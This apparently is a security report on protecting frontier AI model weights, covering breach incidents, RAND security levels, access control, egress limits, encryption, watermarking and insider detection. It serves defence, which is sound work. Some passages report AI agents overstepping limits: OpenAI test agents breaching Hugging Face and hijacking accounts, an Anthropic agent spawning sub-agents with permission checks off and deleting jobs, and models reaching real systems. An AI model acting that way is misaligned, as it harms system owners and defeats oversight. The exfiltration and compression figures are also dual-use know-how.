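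A company that runs a public forum expects strangers to attack the forum, so it keeps its secrets elsewhere. OpenAI had kept its secrets separate from its forum, but the shared login connected the two. Neither fault alone would have been enough, as in the hypothetical chain from a university partner's notebook to unreleased weights.

The researchers told OpenAI what they had found about three hours after getting into the forum, and it released a fix within 14 hours. The vulnerable component had been out of date for about a year, but nobody has said when the sign-on fault began, so it is unclear how long the route had been open. Deutscher dates the break-in to 24 June and says that the researchers succeeded with the help of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released that day. But Anthropic released the model on 24 July, so the break-in probably happened a month later than the article states.

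Deutscher reports access to the code, not theft of it, and doesn't mention weights. There is no public evidence that anyone else had used the same route earlier. But if the Journal's sources are right, the exposure was serious even if no weights were exposed, because a rival could use such know-how in its next model.

OpenAI's code was exposed twice in 2026, in May through employees' devices and later through the forum. In both cases, an employee's ordinary access determined what the outsiders could read, though they did not need an insider's cooperation.

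### Hugging Face as a shared host

A company that keeps a private model on Hugging Face relies on Hugging Face's security as well as its own. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems through a vulnerability in the handling of uploaded datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder then obtained poorly protected credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own services and relied mainly on them for the rest of the attack, in the view of SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

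AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the agents had also hijacked two users' accounts in May, though researchers found no evidence that this earlier activity led to a breach of the site.

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the July intrusion, which spread through several internal systems over a weekend. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had found that the intruder accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several service credentials, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

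In that first notice, the company ruled out changes to public models, as far as it could tell, but did not establish whether the intruder had read private ones. In a later account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that the only customer content accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection with tests of hacking ability and their solutions. The intruder had also read some operational records of searches on the dataset server and obtained the source code of a program that processes datasets. If those five datasets were the only customer content accessed, the intruder did not read any customer's private models.

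Hugging Face reached this conclusion, and according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to the investigation. Both companies had reasons to want the damage to be small. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a lack of bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that nothing was taken. This objection is weaker for large models than for a file of test answers, which might go unnoticed in ordinary traffic.

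The intruder may have taken no private models because it did not want them, rather than because they were well protected. The five datasets suggest that it was looking for test solutions. The July disclosure does not say whether the credentials the intruder obtained could have opened private models, which would matter more to a customer than how many datasets it read.

Customers may also have been less able to protect themselves from the breach than from the exposure Lasso discovered. Lasso reached private models with tokens that their users had published, so careful users were safe. An intruder inside the host might not need any customer's token. A company could have set every permission on its private models correctly and still have had them stolen, along with its competitors' models on the same site.

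Hugging Face closed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their own tokens.

### Exposure, stolen code and stolen weights

The seven incidents differ in what outsiders could reach and in what they are known to have copied.

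| Incident | Kind of fault | What was exposed | Code stolen? | Weights stolen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage token, 2020–23 | Misconfiguration | 38 TB of private files, including passwords | None reported | None reported |
| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Exposed credentials and a vulnerability | Over 10,000 private models | None reported | Researchers copied one private Microsoft model as proof |
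| Vertex AI, reported 2024 | Vulnerabilities, with broad default rights | Other models in the same project | None reported | Researchers copied only their own test models |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Attack through a supplier, probably with stolen credentials | Part of its private code | Probably; Mistral admits access and the sellers claim about 450 repositories | No sign of it |
| OpenAI employees' devices, May 2026 | Attack through a supplier | A limited set of code repositories | Credentials taken; extent of any code theft unclear | None reported |
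| OpenAI's repository, 2026 | Vulnerability and misconfiguration | Internal code, including "algorithmic secrets" according to unnamed sources | None reported | None reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Vulnerability and exposed credentials | Internal datasets, service credentials, some source code and five customer datasets | Yes, the source code of a data-processing program | None, according to Hugging Face |

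In these cases, only researchers are confirmed to have copied private models. Criminals probably took code from Mistral, but none of the cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by an outsider. This may be partly because companies keep code and weights in different places. Developers edit code on their own laptops, so malicious software on a laptop reaches code and credentials first. The weights are usually on servers, so even an attacker with good credentials would need more time to find them.

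The cases found by researchers may also make theft look rarer than it is. Suppose a thief and a researcher are equally good at finding a fault. The thief will find it first about half the time and has no reason to tell anyone. When the researcher later reports the fault, the owner may describe it as an exposure with no known theft. Microsoft's token was public for almost three years before Wiz reported it, long enough for somebody else to find it first.

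None of these cases shows a thief getting into a model repository through a misconfiguration, though that scenario, described by OWASP, is still plausible. Microsoft's token was the only pure misconfiguration, and Wiz reported no private language model in the storage the token opened. At OpenAI, the researchers could use the misconfiguration only after exploiting a flaw in the forum's software.

Credentials and accounts are a more consistent weakness. In nearly every case, the outsiders used a published token, a service account or an employee's account, and they probably did so at Mistral too. Fixing a vulnerability closes one way of getting such access, but how much an outsider with access can read depends on the permissions the company has given the account.

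## Restricting who can reach the weights

Restricting permissions hinders both insiders and outsiders who take over an employee's account. OWASP lists this first in its advice on preventing model theft, recommending strong authentication and access controls for model repositories and training environments. Its list gives no numbers and doesn't say in what order to adopt the measures. RAND is more specific, and its security levels show how early a company should adopt each control.

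| Control | RAND level | Effect on an outsider | Effect on an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions by role | SL1 | Limits what one stolen account can open | Limits which staff can open the weights |
| Phishing-resistant login | SL2 | Makes a stolen password useless by itself | Almost none |
| Removal of unneeded permissions | SL2 | Leaves fewer forgotten accounts to take over | Stops access from outlasting the job |
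| Tracking of copies | SL2, stricter at SL3 | Finds weights in badly protected places | Makes an unapproved copy easier to spot |
| Configuration checks | SL2 | Find settings that let strangers in | Find permissions that are too broad |
| Multiparty authorisation | SL3 | One stolen account is not enough | One thief is not enough |
| Interfaces that withhold the files | SL3 | A stolen account gives use of the model, not a copy | The same |

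### Proving who is asking

At SL1, RAND accepts a two-step login with a password and a code from a text message or an app. An attacker can get around this with a fake login page. When an engineer types her password and code into it, the attacker enters them on the real page before the code expires.

SL2 requires a hardware key that follows the FIDO (Fast Identity Online) standard, which protects against fake login pages. When an engineer registers her key with the repository, the key generates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the repository the other. At each login, the repository sends a new random message. The key uses its secret number to sign the message together with the address of the website in her browser, and the repository checks the signature with the other number. The engineer has no code to type into a fake page, and a signature made there doesn't work on the real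 site because the fake page has a different address.

RAND recommends a new signature for every interaction with the weights, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since the last one. Otherwise, malicious software on an engineer's laptop could wait for her to log in and then use the open session.

Hardware keys don't help with programs, which log in with tokens, but a company can also check where a request comes from. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that only devices it manages can log in to systems containing weights. It also says its systems reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Under such a rule, someone who found a token on GitHub could not use it from their own computer.

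RAND also recommends single sign-on at SL1, because it gives a company fewer ways to log in to defend. The drawback is that the company has to protect every service that uses the shared login as carefully as the most sensitive one, as the break-in through OpenAI's user forum showed.

Better login does almost nothing against an insider, who really is the person she claims to be.

### Permissions that fit the job

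Under role-based access control, a company assigns permissions to jobs instead of to named people. An engineer who joins the inference team receives that team's role, and when she moves to another team, an administrator removes the role and its permissions. The rule of least privilege is that each role should include only the permissions its work requires. A company can have clearly defined roles and still break this rule, for example by letting all of them read the weights.

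RAND's SL1 requires only a few predefined access roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. Engineers may make up most of an AI company's staff, so these roles keep recruiters and accountants away from the weights but exclude few people who could use them. SL2 limits access to relevant employees, though RAND counts the full development team as relevant.

The hypothetical company that lets all 400 of its researchers download the weights could ask what they use them for. Suppose 230 only query the model, 100 fine-tune it, 50 run experiments on its inner workings, and 20 set up copies on new servers. If the company replaces its single access role with four, only those 20 need permission to copy the files, provided the other 380 have another way to do their work.

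The faults in Google's Vertex AI showed that programs need narrow roles too. RAND's lifecycle guide recommends role-based permissions against both model theft and "broken function level authorization". In that fault, a system checks that users have logged in but not whether they may perform a particular action, so an ordinary user can give an administrator's commands.

When an employee leaves, the company has to close her account, cancel any tokens she created for programs, and change any passwords she shared with her team. Otherwise the tokens and passwords keep working. When people change teams, their old permissions are easier to overlook because they still work at the company. At SL2, RAND wants the security team to keep track of which people, devices and programs have access to what, and to frequently remove permissions that are no longer needed. At SL3, nobody has permanent access.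 Permissions expire unless someone renews them, so a forgotten account loses its access.

Removing access on an employee's last day is too late to stop thieves who act in their final weeks. Even ending access as soon as someone resigns would not have prevented the upload xAI alleges, because Xuechen Li had not yet resigned. Short-lived permissions work better because they don't depend on the company knowing someone plans to leave.

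### A central registry and automatic checks

OWASP recommends a central model registry that lists each version of an organisation's models, with its owner, its location and the accounts allowed to use it. Staff and programs fetch models through the registry, so the organisation can control access in one place. OWASP also recommends automated deployment with approval steps. Once someone has approved a version, a program can move it from the registry to the inference servers without an engineer handling the files.

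OWASP's advice mentions only models "used in production", which could leave out an unreleased model or a late checkpoint. RAND's measures cover all copies of the weights. At SL2, the weights must not be stored on laptops, and the company must either prevent copies that break its rules or search for them regularly. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. RAND considers centralisation a prerequisite for many other controls, but it also means that one wrong setting in the registry could expose every model the company has.

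A company can catch wrong settings by recording the ones it intends and running a program that compares them with the live ones. If an administrator accidentally makes public a storage folder that only one team should be able to open, the next check would find the difference and could reverse the change. If the checks run once a day, however, the folder might stay public for almost 24 hours.

It is better to catch a misconfiguration before it takes effect. In security plans added to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) in October 2024, Anthropic said it would define all new production infrastructure in code and have its security team review changes. A reviewer can then see a line that would open a folder to the public before anyone runs the code. The company also planned regular audits of its cloud settings.

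For SL3, RAND recommends that companies enforce their rules through software wherever feasible, instead of telling people how to behave. It cites a mistake that instructions can't prevent: people have sent millions of emails meant for the American military, whose addresses end in .mil, to Mali, whose addresses end in .ml.

An automatic check can only compare the settings it can read with recorded intentions. It could not have found Microsoft's storage token by listing the account's tokens, because Microsoft's cloud kept no such list. It would also approve the permission for all 400 researchers, because that permission matches the company's policy.

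### A second person's approval

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes multiparty authorisation as a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems. An engineer has to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. For example, she might request two hours with one checkpoint to investigate a fault. Her colleague reads the request and approves it with his hardware key, and the system issues her a credential that expires two hours later. Anthropic said that large technology companies already used this method widely and that even new AI companies with modest resources could adopt it.

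Code needs the same protection, because anyone who can change the program that guards the weights can disable it. At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve every update to sensitive code. It warns that engineers may be able to bypass this approval with a "force submit" command or by opening the files outside the usual tools. For a full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data centre, RAND recommends that several people approve each request, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance.

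How well a colleague's approval protects the weights depends on how carefully the colleague reads each request. Someone who receives thirty reasonable requests a week may stop reading them, and a thief can write one that sounds just as reasonable. Reducing the number of legitimate requests therefore makes approval a more effective check.

### Using a model without reading its files

Anyone who can read a weight file can copy it, so at SL3 RAND wants even authorised users to work through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three designs for this interface.

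One way to restrict access to the weights is to have people use the model through a narrow service that the security team has checked. For ordinary questions, the service accepts text and returns only the model's output. Fine-tuning requires more access, and RAND suggests two functions for trusted researchers. The first runs an input through the model and returns the results from its final layer. The researcher then calculates how the error would change if those results changed slightly. The second function takes these figures, called gradients, and works backwards through the model to calculate the gradients for the input. The researcher gets the information needed for training without receiving the weights.

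Such a service is easy to design badly. RAND points out that an attacker could extract all the weights using a function that returns a single weight by its position. At a million calls a second, a simple loop would copy 70 billion weights in under 20 hours. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own formula for the error, presumably because they could write one that returns information about the weights instead.

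Another design lets researchers run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave it. RAND gives the example of a yearly limit of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights.

The remaining design is a computer with no network connection, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. Researchers can read the weights freely there because they can take away only what they remember or write on paper. This gives them the most freedom, but it is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

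RAND would let at most 100 people access the output-limited server and at most 50 access the isolated computer. Only 20 people could copy the weights.

### How much a smaller group helps

Suppose that each person able to copy the weights has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning thief in any year, independently of everyone else. The figure is invented. If n people can copy the weights, the yearly chance that at least one of them turns thief is:

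1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a theft takes two people, what matters is the chance that at least two turn thief in the same year:

1 − 0.999ⁿ − n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

| People able to copy the weights | If one thief is enough | If two must collude |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

On these numbers, reducing the group from 400 to 20 helps more than requiring a second person's approval. The smaller group alone would leave a company with a 2 per cent chance of theft each year, compared with 6 per cent for the approval requirement alone.

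Doing both gives the 0.02 per cent figure, but that is too low because it is correct only if the thieves decide independently, and a recruiter can deliberately approach two people. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an intelligence service tries to recruit a pair, and a one-in-ten chance that it succeeds. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk, five times the original figure. Friends who share a grievance or plan to start a company together would not decide independently either.

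A second approver gives no protection against an administrator who can reset both employees' keys or change the approval rule, because that administrator can steal the weights alone. One such administrator adds another 0.1 per cent. An outsider who takes over the administrator's account can do the same, even if the administrator is honest.

The calculation also assumes that a thief needs a dishonest partner, but a careless colleague might also approve the request. If honest colleagues approve one false request in ten, a lone thief among the 20 adds about 0.2 per cent to the yearly risk.

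Adding these to the original 0.02 per cent brings the risk to about 0.4 per cent, 20 times as much. That is a fifth of the 2 per cent risk from 20 people who can act without approval, so the control is still worth having. But a company would gain more by removing shared administrators and making approvers read the requests than by adding a third approver who behaves like the second.

### Whether access control can close both routes

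An optimist could argue that access control, if a company does it properly, is a complete answer to insiders and misconfigurations. The argument needs four premises:

1. The company knows where every copy of the weights is.
2. Every person and program has only the permissions it needs.
3. The controls themselves are correctly configured.
4. People authorised to use the weights cannot copy them.

If the first three premises are true, no forgotten copy or wrong setting gives an outsider a way in. If the fourth is also true, an insider can't take a copy out. The premises are hard to make true, and even if they hold, an attacker could still exploit a flaw in the software.

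Companies sometimes have good reasons to make more copies of the weights, such as deploying a model on other companies' machines. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies presumably run in data centres that Anthropic doesn't control. RAND's SL3 rules out access to the weights by any third-party service, so a company that meets it can use someone else's cloud only if the provider can't read the weights. Confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while processing it, could help with this. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial use.

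The best way to deal with unknown copies is to prevent them rather than hunt for them. Anthropic says its cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Such a rule would keep an engineer from leaving a checkpoint in the wrong bucket, but it can't protect a copy that a customer legitimately holds. Miqu, for example, leaked even though Mistral presumably knew that its customer had the model.

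Permissions rarely match need exactly, because needs change faster than anyone can update the permissions. The "break glass" access that worried RAND is the hardest case, because a company can't simply abolish it. An engineer still has to repair the service if it fails while the usual approver is asleep.

A company can make an emergency account less dangerous by requiring two people to open it, alerting the security team whenever they do, and changing the credentials afterwards. RAND's SL5 goes further and forbids any alternative way to recover the encryption keys. A company that lost its keys would then lose its model, and few companies would risk that with their main product. Emergency access therefore weakens the second premise, but a closely supervised account is much less dangerous than one that people use for convenience.

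AI agents make it harder to define who needs access, since an agent may act with all the permissions of the employee who started it. The rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident on an Anthropic computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

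The third premise is especially doubtful because a broken control can look exactly like a working one. According to rud.is, a setting switched off Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content in traffic from its human-feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, and also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models while the filters were off. The incident did not involve access to weights, but it shows that a company that takes security seriously can leave an important control off for almost a year.

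Outside partners can make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a misconfigured test environment at another organisation. The mistake gave Anthropic's models internet access, and they got into real computer systems.

RAND recommends two independent security layers at SL3. If each layer were misconfigured 5 per cent of the time, both would be misconfigured at once only 0.25 per cent of the time. But layers that share a login system or an administrator are not independent. Regular testing also helps. For example, an account without permission could try to download a weight file every day and raise an alarm if it succeeded. This would have a good chance of finding a misconfiguration that nobody thought to look for, though only on the path it tested.

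The main objection to the claim that authorised people can't copy a model's weights is that interpretability researchers, who study how the model produces its answers, may need to examine any of those weights. RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability and debugging software requires full access and therefore doesn't fit any of its three designs. Its experts also disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

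Companies have a strong incentive not to slow their researchers down. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the weights. He also wanted researchers to feel that his team was helping them succeed.

The reply is that researchers could do much of this work on smaller models, on output-limited servers or in an isolated room. Anthropic has been testing part of this idea, according to its public safety roadmap. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security. The progress on isolation is encouraging, but running a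 finished model in isolation is easier than doing open-ended research on one.

Even if every researcher accepted such limits, somebody would still have to copy the weights to new servers. So the fourth premise can't be literally true, and RAND's 20 people are a compromise. The argument works better against outsiders, because a company can correct a stray copy or a wrong setting once it finds one. Against insiders, access control can reduce the number of possible thieves and make them need help, but the company must also be able to notice or slow the copying.

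### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic's February report lists ten notable security controls for weights. Besides the device, location and storage rules, they include a second employee's approval for access, hardware keys, and a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. Employees' devices run only software the company has approved, and barriers separate networks of different sensitivity. The remaining controls concern monitoring and limits on outgoing data.

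Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which it described as non-binding, also included detailed permissions for each role and research tools that give no direct access to weights. Neither measure appears among the ten controls, but Anthropic may have adopted them anyway, since the list covers only "notable" controls. Restricted research tools are important for protecting against insiders, so it would be useful to know whether Anthropic uses them.

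Anthropic applies these controls as part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under them. Since May 2025 the company has excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that this level is meant to stop. The February report defines these as any insiders, whatever their skill, who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which includes everyone who would ask a colleague for approval. The second approval may still stop many of them, but Anthropic does not claim to be protected against them.

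Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry is more demanding. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it asks that weight theft not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access". According to rud.is, Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of software flaws.

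OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against insiders. VentureBeat quotes its statement that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft. Other organisations used its most capable models through an API, the narrow kind of interface that RAND recommends for ordinary questions. In 2024 OpenAI described its research systems more fully and said that more than one person had to approve access to storage containing sensitive weights.

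According to prosecutors in the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, Google checked the identity of each device before admitting it to the corporate network, required two-step login, and restricted some sensitive information to employees whose jobs involved it. These controls would not have stopped Ding from reading the files, because his job involved them. The indictment does not describe how Google protects the weights of Gemini.

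These statements come from different years and serve different purposes, so they can't show which company protects its weights best. Companies also have good reason to omit details that would help an attacker.

Outsiders have checked only some of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and commented on whether the removals were appropriate, but this review did not test the controls described. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking an Anthropic security system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. According to rud.is, that system monitors how employees and agents use AI models, so the exercise did not test who could read the weights.

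The August 2026 report again listed ten controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In the February report, the description of second-person approval has a footnote about redacted content, so readers can't tell whether some accounts are exempt from this requirement. RAND's SL2 requires an accredited outside organisation to review a system and try to break into it before the owner considers it secure. A company could publish that it had passed such a test, and what the test covered, without revealing how its defences work.

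In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key for Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work, and the access stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped Anthropic off. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable at the time. Anthropic says nobody took any weights. The restrictions on who could use the model had failed, but the key only let the contractors send it requests, not access its files.

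## Detecting and slowing the copying of weights

Anthropic learned of the contractors' misuse only from an outsider's tip. A company that depends on tips may never learn that someone has copied its weights. When a thief has permission to read the files or gets in through a misconfigured system, the company needs its own ways to detect the copying, slow it down, or make the copy useless or traceable.

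### Logs, alerts and decoys

At SL1, RAND asks companies to log which account opened the weights and when. At SL2, it asks them to record every sensitive interaction in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones, so that an administrator who steals the weights can't delete the evidence. Keeping the log off employees' own computers also helps, because a thief can delete records there, as xAI alleges that Xuechen Li did.

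Logging doesn't stop copying, and a log is useful only if somebody reads it before it expires. According to prosecutors, Google found Linwei Ding's early uploads in its network records only after it learned about his start-up. Logs also record only which account was used, so an entry under an engineer's name may come from someone who stole her token.

Companies use anomaly detection software because nobody can read millions of log entries. The software learns what is normal for each account or server and raises an alert when activity departs from it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that an inference server does only one job, so unusual traffic should be fairly easy to spot. But its workload varies so much that a theft could go unnoticed. Research computers are harder to monitor because their users try new things every week.

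A decoy, or honeypot, is a file, server or credential that looks valuable but has no real use. For example, a company might put a folder of meaningless numbers next to its real checkpoints and name it after an unreleased model. Nobody's work requires opening the folder, so an alert from it is much stronger evidence of theft than an unusually large download. RAND recommends decoys at SL3. They work best against an outsider who has taken over an account and is exploring. An insider who takes files from her own project already knows where the real ones are, so she has no reason to touch a decoy. Some alerts will have innocent causes, such as a curious colleague opening the folder or a backup program copying it.

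Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections that it collected security logs centrally and analysed them automatically, had automated alerts for suspicious activity, and set up honeypots. It did not say how often any of these methods had caught someone.

### How long a copy takes to leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Unlike an alert, it doesn't depend on recognising the thief. The time needed to copy a file out of the network is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate.

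The weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy them overnight, in about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take about 18.5 days.

Slowing the copying with an egress limit helps only if the company also monitors for it and notices before the copy is complete. Suppose the company has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the copying each day. The chance of noticing it within d days is then 1 − 0.95ᵈ, which is about 1 per cent for the 4.4-hour copy and 61 per cent for the 18.5-day copy.

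Anything that makes the stolen material smaller weakens the limit:

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| The same model rounded to 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| The same model compressed sixteenfold | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 70 billion parameters at 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
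| The code archive that Mistral's attackers advertised | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 67 minutes |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 MB | Under 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds |

The sixteenfold figure comes from Brown and colleagues, who estimate that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100. Companies compress models to run efficiently, but a thief can compress them further by accepting a copy that needs costly repair before it works well. In the researchers' scenarios, this would cut the time for a theft from months to days. In the example above, sixteenfold compression would reduce the chance of catching the thief from 61 per cent to about 6 per cent.

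There is little evidence that large models can be compressed this much. The best result came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost less than two percentage points on a standard test of knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters lost about nine points at a milder level of compression, though the researchers also did less to repair it. They think larger models may be easier to compress, but they didn't fully test any. Even so, a company should not set its limit on the assumption that a thief will take the full-sized file. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.

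Egress limits offer almost no protection to code or documents. RAND suggests a yearly limit for a research server of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that would still allow almost 20 gigabytes out, nearly four times the size of the archive advertised as Mistral's code. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so RAND adds a ban on unauthorised devices at SL4.

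A limit on outbound data can't be lower than the traffic customers pay for. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives about 30 kilobytes of text a day. With 100 million users, that makes 3 terabytes a day, more than the whole 2-terabyte model. If each user also received one image a day, the total would be about 50 times as high. A single limit for a popular service would therefore be too high to protect the weights.

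Limiting each server's outgoing data works better. If 1,000 servers shared the 3 terabytes equally, each could be limited to 3 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controlled one would need nearly two years to remove 2 terabytes. The thief could still try to hide data in the server's answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) concludes that checking those answers can limit such leakage but cannot rule it out, and would not stop small secrets from leaking.

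RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. They may have had different systems in mind. A server that only answers questions in text has a small and predictable output, but researchers often need to move large files between data centres, and a low limit would delay them.

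### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says they restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its weights, and that security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company presented most of its other measures as established practice, but described these controls as more experimental.

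Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until removing weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems in other ways. It said the work had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This benefit is plausible whatever the final limit, because a company has to know how data leaves its systems before it can restrict the flow. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the egress controls were a step towards this.

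The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. It also doesn't specify exactly which systems the limit covers or who can grant exceptions. Anthropic's list of further work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general.

### Making a copy unreadable

Encryption at rest scrambles a stored file so that only someone with the key can read it. RAND calls for it at SL1 and above. It protects weights on a stolen disk or a discarded backup, but how well it protects against misconfiguration depends on who controls the key. In the simplest arrangement, the storage service controls it and automatically decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them. If an administrator makes the folder public by mistake, strangers receive readable weights.

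At SL2, RAND requires a separate key management system and separate authentication for the keys. A stranger who downloaded the encrypted 2-terabyte file from the public folder would then be unable to read it. An engineer allowed to use the key could still make a readable copy, and so could an intruder who took over her account.

An inference server has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so they normally sit unprotected in its memory. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory, and the processor decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read. To get the decryption key, the processor must first send the key management system a signed statement identifying the program it is running. If someone has altered the program, the statement won't match the approved one and the system won't release the key.

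Under confidential computing, the chip will still run any function in the approved program, including one that exports the weights. An insider who can get a harmful change approved could therefore take the weights without breaking the encryption. A flaw in the chip could also defeat the protection altogether. RAND requires confidential computing only at SL4 and above.

### Marks that trace a leaked copy

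An owner can make a leak traceable by putting a different watermark in each copy of the model. The watermark is a very slight change to some of the weights, which leaves the model working as before. Mistral said the leaked Miqu model had a watermark.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark that can record when a copy of a model was made and which server it came from. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, so a company could easily mark every copy it makes. The mark survived further training of the model, and the researchers recovered it without errors. But they tested it on only one layer of one model, and did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

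A mark identifies only which copy was stolen, so if 50 researchers use the same marked copy, the owner still needs access logs to narrow down the list. The owner also has to obtain the stolen file to read the mark, so marks don't help against a government that runs a stolen model in secret. They are probably most useful for deterring leaks by customers and partners, who know that the owner could trace a leak back to them.

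### Twenty false alarms for one thief

Suppose that a company with 2,000 staff has one thief among them. It uses a detector that catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average, the result is:

- thieves flagged: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- honest people flagged: 1,999 × 0.01 ≈ 20

The chance that any one flagged person is the thief is therefore 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 4 per cent. Thieves are so rare that even a small error rate among honest people produces most of the alarms.

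The list is still useful. Before the search, each employee had a one in 2,000 chance of being the thief. Now each of the roughly 21 people on the list has about a one in 23 chance. Investigators can first look for an approved request that explains the download, check whether the files belong to the person's project, and see where the data went, all without questioning anyone. Suppose these checks clear 90 per cent of the honest people but only 10 per cent of thieves. That leaves, on average, about two honest people and 0.8 thieves, few enough to investigate properly. The company could suspend their access to the weights while it investigates.

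That second calculation is optimistic because it assumes the checks make independent mistakes. An engineer on an unusual but legitimate project might trigger all of them. An alert is therefore a very poor reason to fire someone, though it is a good reason to look for more evidence.

Repeating the search wrongly flags more honest employees. If the company runs it every week and each search flags 1 per cent of honest employees at random, an honest employee has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵²) of being flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly because their jobs are unusual.

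A company can measure its false alarms within weeks, but it can't easily measure the 90 per cent detection rate, since it has hardly any known weight thieves to test the detector on. RAND's SL4 includes staged attempts to remove weights, which would give a rough detection rate for the methods the testers think of.

Restricting access also reduces false alarms. If only 20 people can copy the weights and the detector monitors only them, it wrongly flags someone about once in five searches. This is a good reason to monitor people with access to the weights closely and other staff lightly.

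### The case for and against monitoring staff

Access controls still allow a few people to copy the weights, and monitoring is the main way to discover a theft by one of them. Security logs led xAI to the upload it alleges. OpenAI says its internal AI models helped it identify the engineer accused of hiding a recorder, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. Monitoring may also deter people who know about it, and at SL3, RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors interactions with the weights.

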